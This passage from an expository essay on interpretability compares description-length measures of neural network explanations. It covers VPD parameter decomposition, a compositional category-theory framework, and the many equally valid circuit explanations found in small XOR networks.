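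The weights in the table set exchange rates that are far from one bit for one bit. The decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues report uses an average of 205 subcomponents per token out of about 10,000. Identifying each one takes 13.3 bits, so the list takes about 2,700 bits. The network's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so anyone can specify the next token in 15.6 bits without a model. If the next token were the only thing to explain, a two-part total that counted every bit equally would be lowest with an empty list. The long list makes sense only as a description of what the network does to produce its output, as in Gross's proposal to compress the record of running it.

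### A small language model

The network has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are in the 24 matrices that VPD decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end. These contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, so the full dictionary may be no shorter than the original weights. The saving is in describing the computation on a single token, where the 205 subcomponents involved contain at most 790,000 numbers.

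The next table shows how well parts of the decomposition predict new text. The last column gives the point in training at which the original network had the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

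The subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant still affect the loss, which falls from 2.94 to 2.72 when they are all switched on. An optimiser can also exploit them by searching for damaging removals. The divergence from the original network was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40 after 320 steps.

However, requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with equal numbers of each. Their total is zero, but an adversary who removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 0.5. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with remainders that cancel in practice but not in the worst case. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it is harder to exploit accidents of a single input. They have not settled how much robustness an explanation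 needs.

Transcoders imitate a layer's input-output behaviour using sparse features. VPD gave lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. When the transcoders were also trained on the network's final output, the best of them beat VPD under their training conditions. Under other conditions, such as when earlier layers passed on errors that were absent from training, the transcoders' loss rose by up to 3.5, while VPD's rose by 0.32 to 0.42.

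VPD also avoided much of the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. It used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents (by a slightly different count) across an eightfold range of dictionary sizes, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

Some subcomponents have functions that would be hard to find by studying the network's own units. For example, one pair in the second layer makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced that attention, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect.

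### Short lists and simple computations

Bushnaq and colleagues want short descriptions of the computation, and concede that a short list of active parameters is "merely a proxy measure" for this. Their limits on subcomponents are also proxies, and they have no reason to think these are the best available. They know of no principled, general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

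One of their examples is a theoretical network in which layers of 21 units hold 64 separate circuits, only one of them active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and the weights of the eight circuits in a group add up to a matrix that is one column times one row. A decomposition can therefore have 64 subcomponents, one for each circuit, or eight, each doing eight unrelated computations. Exactly one subcomponent is active either way, so the importance term is the same for both. The version with eight has the shorter dictionary, and its indices take 3 bits instead of 6. But someone who knows only which group's subcomponent is active can't tell which of the eight computations took place.

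Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency term to favour the 64. Whether counting precision bits makes the 64 the shorter description depends on how often the sender transmits the weights. Suppose a subcomponent has 1,536 numbers and needs 8 bits per number when it is used 1,000 times. Splitting it into two subcomponents with 500 uses each reduces the precision to 7.5 bits per number if n is 2. If the sender transmits the weights with every use, the total falls from 12.3 million bits to 11.5 million. If the sender transmits them only once, the total rises from 12,288 bits to 23,040, because there are now two subcomponents to send.

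The same choice arises when Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components. They minimise

Σ s × (log2 k + α r),

where k is the number of groups, s is how often a group is active and r is how many subcomponents it contains. The logarithm is the cost of an index for a receiver who already has the dictionary. The other term is for a receiver who gets one input's explanation in isolation and needs the weights too. Someone has to choose α, which sets the balance between these receivers, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully. For two equally common subcomponents among 10,000, an α of 1 favours merging them if each is active in at least 13% of the cases where the other is. An α of 10 raises that threshold to 60%.

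A list of parameter components also leaves out how they combine. Suppose a unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, and components A and B each add 1 to that input. Either alone produces nothing, but together they produce 0.5. The list "A and B" would be just as long if they fed separate units, where people could understand each without the other. With 205 active subcomponents, there are 20,910 pairs that might interact this way. In a preliminary check of the layers where such interactions occur, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most pairs in one layer interacted weakly, while a few subcomponents interacted with almost all the others. Their measure does not show how much the interactions affect the network's output.

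### Counting the wiring as well

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a description length that includes how the parts are connected. They use category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving mappings. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes and wires, and one mapping assigns each box the function it computes. An explanation is a second mapping, from the diagram into terms that people understand. It must preserve structure, so that combining the explanations of the boxes in the same way as the boxes themselves gives an explanation of the whole network.

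We can explain a box directly from its place in the diagram or through the function it computes, and the two explanations must agree. A label such as "detects colour" therefore has to fit both the box's place and what it does.

Judging explanations by shortness alone would allow the label "a mathematical function" for everything. Gauderis and colleagues therefore score explanations as two-part descriptions of the network's behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by its length, and its faithfulness by the number of bits needed to correct it. Like Ayonrinde and colleagues, they set a tolerance for error and look for the least complex explanation within it, rather than minimising the sum of the two parts. The tolerance applies to every box, so an explanation that gets the final output right by the wrong steps fails.

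Nobody can measure the length of an explanation in human terms directly, so they derive an upper limit for it:

L(explanation) ≤ L(wiring) + Σ L(box) + L(interpretation).

The last term is the number of bits needed to describe how the boxes' functions translate into human concepts. The proof has two steps. Describing the result of a translation takes no more bits than describing the original and how to translate it, and describing a whole takes no more bits than describing its parts and their arrangement.

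Apart from small constants, both steps are sound if L means the length of the shortest possible description. They can fail for a code that someone might use in practice. In a worked example, Gauderis and colleagues describe a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They use 8 bits to describe each weight and 16 for each box or wire. The last row of the table, which is not theirs, merges two successive boxes in the animal pathway, which is possible because both are linear.

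| Description | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three boxes, colour also reads from the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three boxes, separate pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
| Two boxes, separate pathways | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |

Under this code, the single box's weights alone take 2,048 bits, more than the 1,824 for three boxes and their wiring. The ranking also depends on the precision of the weights. At one bit per weight, the single box takes 304 bits and the three boxes with separate pathways take 344. The two-box version is shorter than either at both precisions, but it removes an intermediate step. If the network really computes that step, the shortest description shows what the network computes but not how it works.

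Under the parsimony criterion of Gauderis and colleagues, restructuring a diagram is worthwhile when it saves at least as many bits on wiring and boxes as it adds to the interpretation. This follows from the definition of total description length. The criterion compares upper limits, so a lower total doesn't prove that the shortest explanation got shorter.

Gauderis and colleagues also prove that every restructuring that shortens the wiring and boxes meets the criterion, but only under a strong assumption about the code. Whenever the code gives one diagram a shorter description than another, people must find that diagram at least as easy to interpret. The result is then immediate, because the interpretation cost never rises. The hard part is finding such a code. They suggest favouring properties they expect people to find easy, such as sparsity, and acknowledge that the code in their example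 doesn't satisfy the assumption. The framework shows where the score depends on a judgment about what people find easy to interpret, but researchers still have to make that judgment.

### How many explanations fit one network

If a network had a single correct decomposition, different runs of VPD should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues matched the output vectors of subcomponents from runs with different random starting points. The best matches had an average similarity of 0.48, where 1 means identical. The same measure was 0.13 for untrained subcomponents and 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. The researchers think there may be many equally faithful decompositions.

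Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a behaviour has only one explanation in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR (whether two inputs differ). An explanation consists of a logical formula and the places in the network where its steps occur.

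They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they removed parts of it, kept every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly by itself, and looked for ways to read the activations of each circuit's units as logic gates. Starting from formulas, they looked for units that could stand for the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interventions, accepting it only if replacing a unit's value with its value on another input changed the network's output exactly as the formula predicted.

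In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. Starting from two formulas gave another 159. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from formulas. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for a formula. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

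Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts include differences that many people would ignore. The same formula in different units counts as two explanations. Two gates also count separately if they differ only in cases that never occur. In one circuit, two units compute NAND and NOR, the negations of AND and OR. NOR is never TRUE when NAND is FALSE, so "NAND or NOR" always has the same value as "NAND", but they still count as different readings of the next unit.

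### Would length pick a winner?

All these explanations reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, so the second part of a two-part description takes 0 bits for each. Only the length of the explanation can distinguish them, and Grünwald found no compelling choice of code for that part.

For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 candidate formulas and list the four that passed. Together, the four have 12 placements in the network. The table counts the logical operations in each formula under three choices of basic gates.

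| Formula | Placements | AND, OR, NOT | With NAND and NOR | With NOR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not (A and B), and (A or B) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| not ((A and B) or not (A or B)) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| the second formula, and (A or B) | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| not ((A and B) or not (A or B) or not (A or B)) | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

With AND, OR and NOT as the basic gates, the formula in the top row is the shortest by one operation. Adding NAND and NOR makes it tie with the formula below it, and adding only NOR makes it one operation longer than that formula. All three sets of gates are ordinary choices. Length rules out the two longest formulas with every set, so it eliminates eight of the 12 explanations without controversy.

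The choice between the two shortest formulas may also matter less than it seems. They use the same units and differ only in which activations count as TRUE, so by De Morgan's laws they could be two ways of writing one explanation. Even then, the step that depends on "A or B" can be in either of two units in the first hidden layer, and description length can't decide between them because naming either unit takes the same number of bits. A code could give one unit a shorter name, but that choice would not be based on anything in the network.

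Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, and question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different one. They suggest stricter tests, including a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out. VPD's requirement is a test of this kind. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with everything else removed, whereas VPD also requires the output to stay the same when any of the other parts are switched back on, fully or partly. VPD's test, which they did not apply, might reject some of the 85 circuits because of how the network behaves, before anyone has to choose a code.
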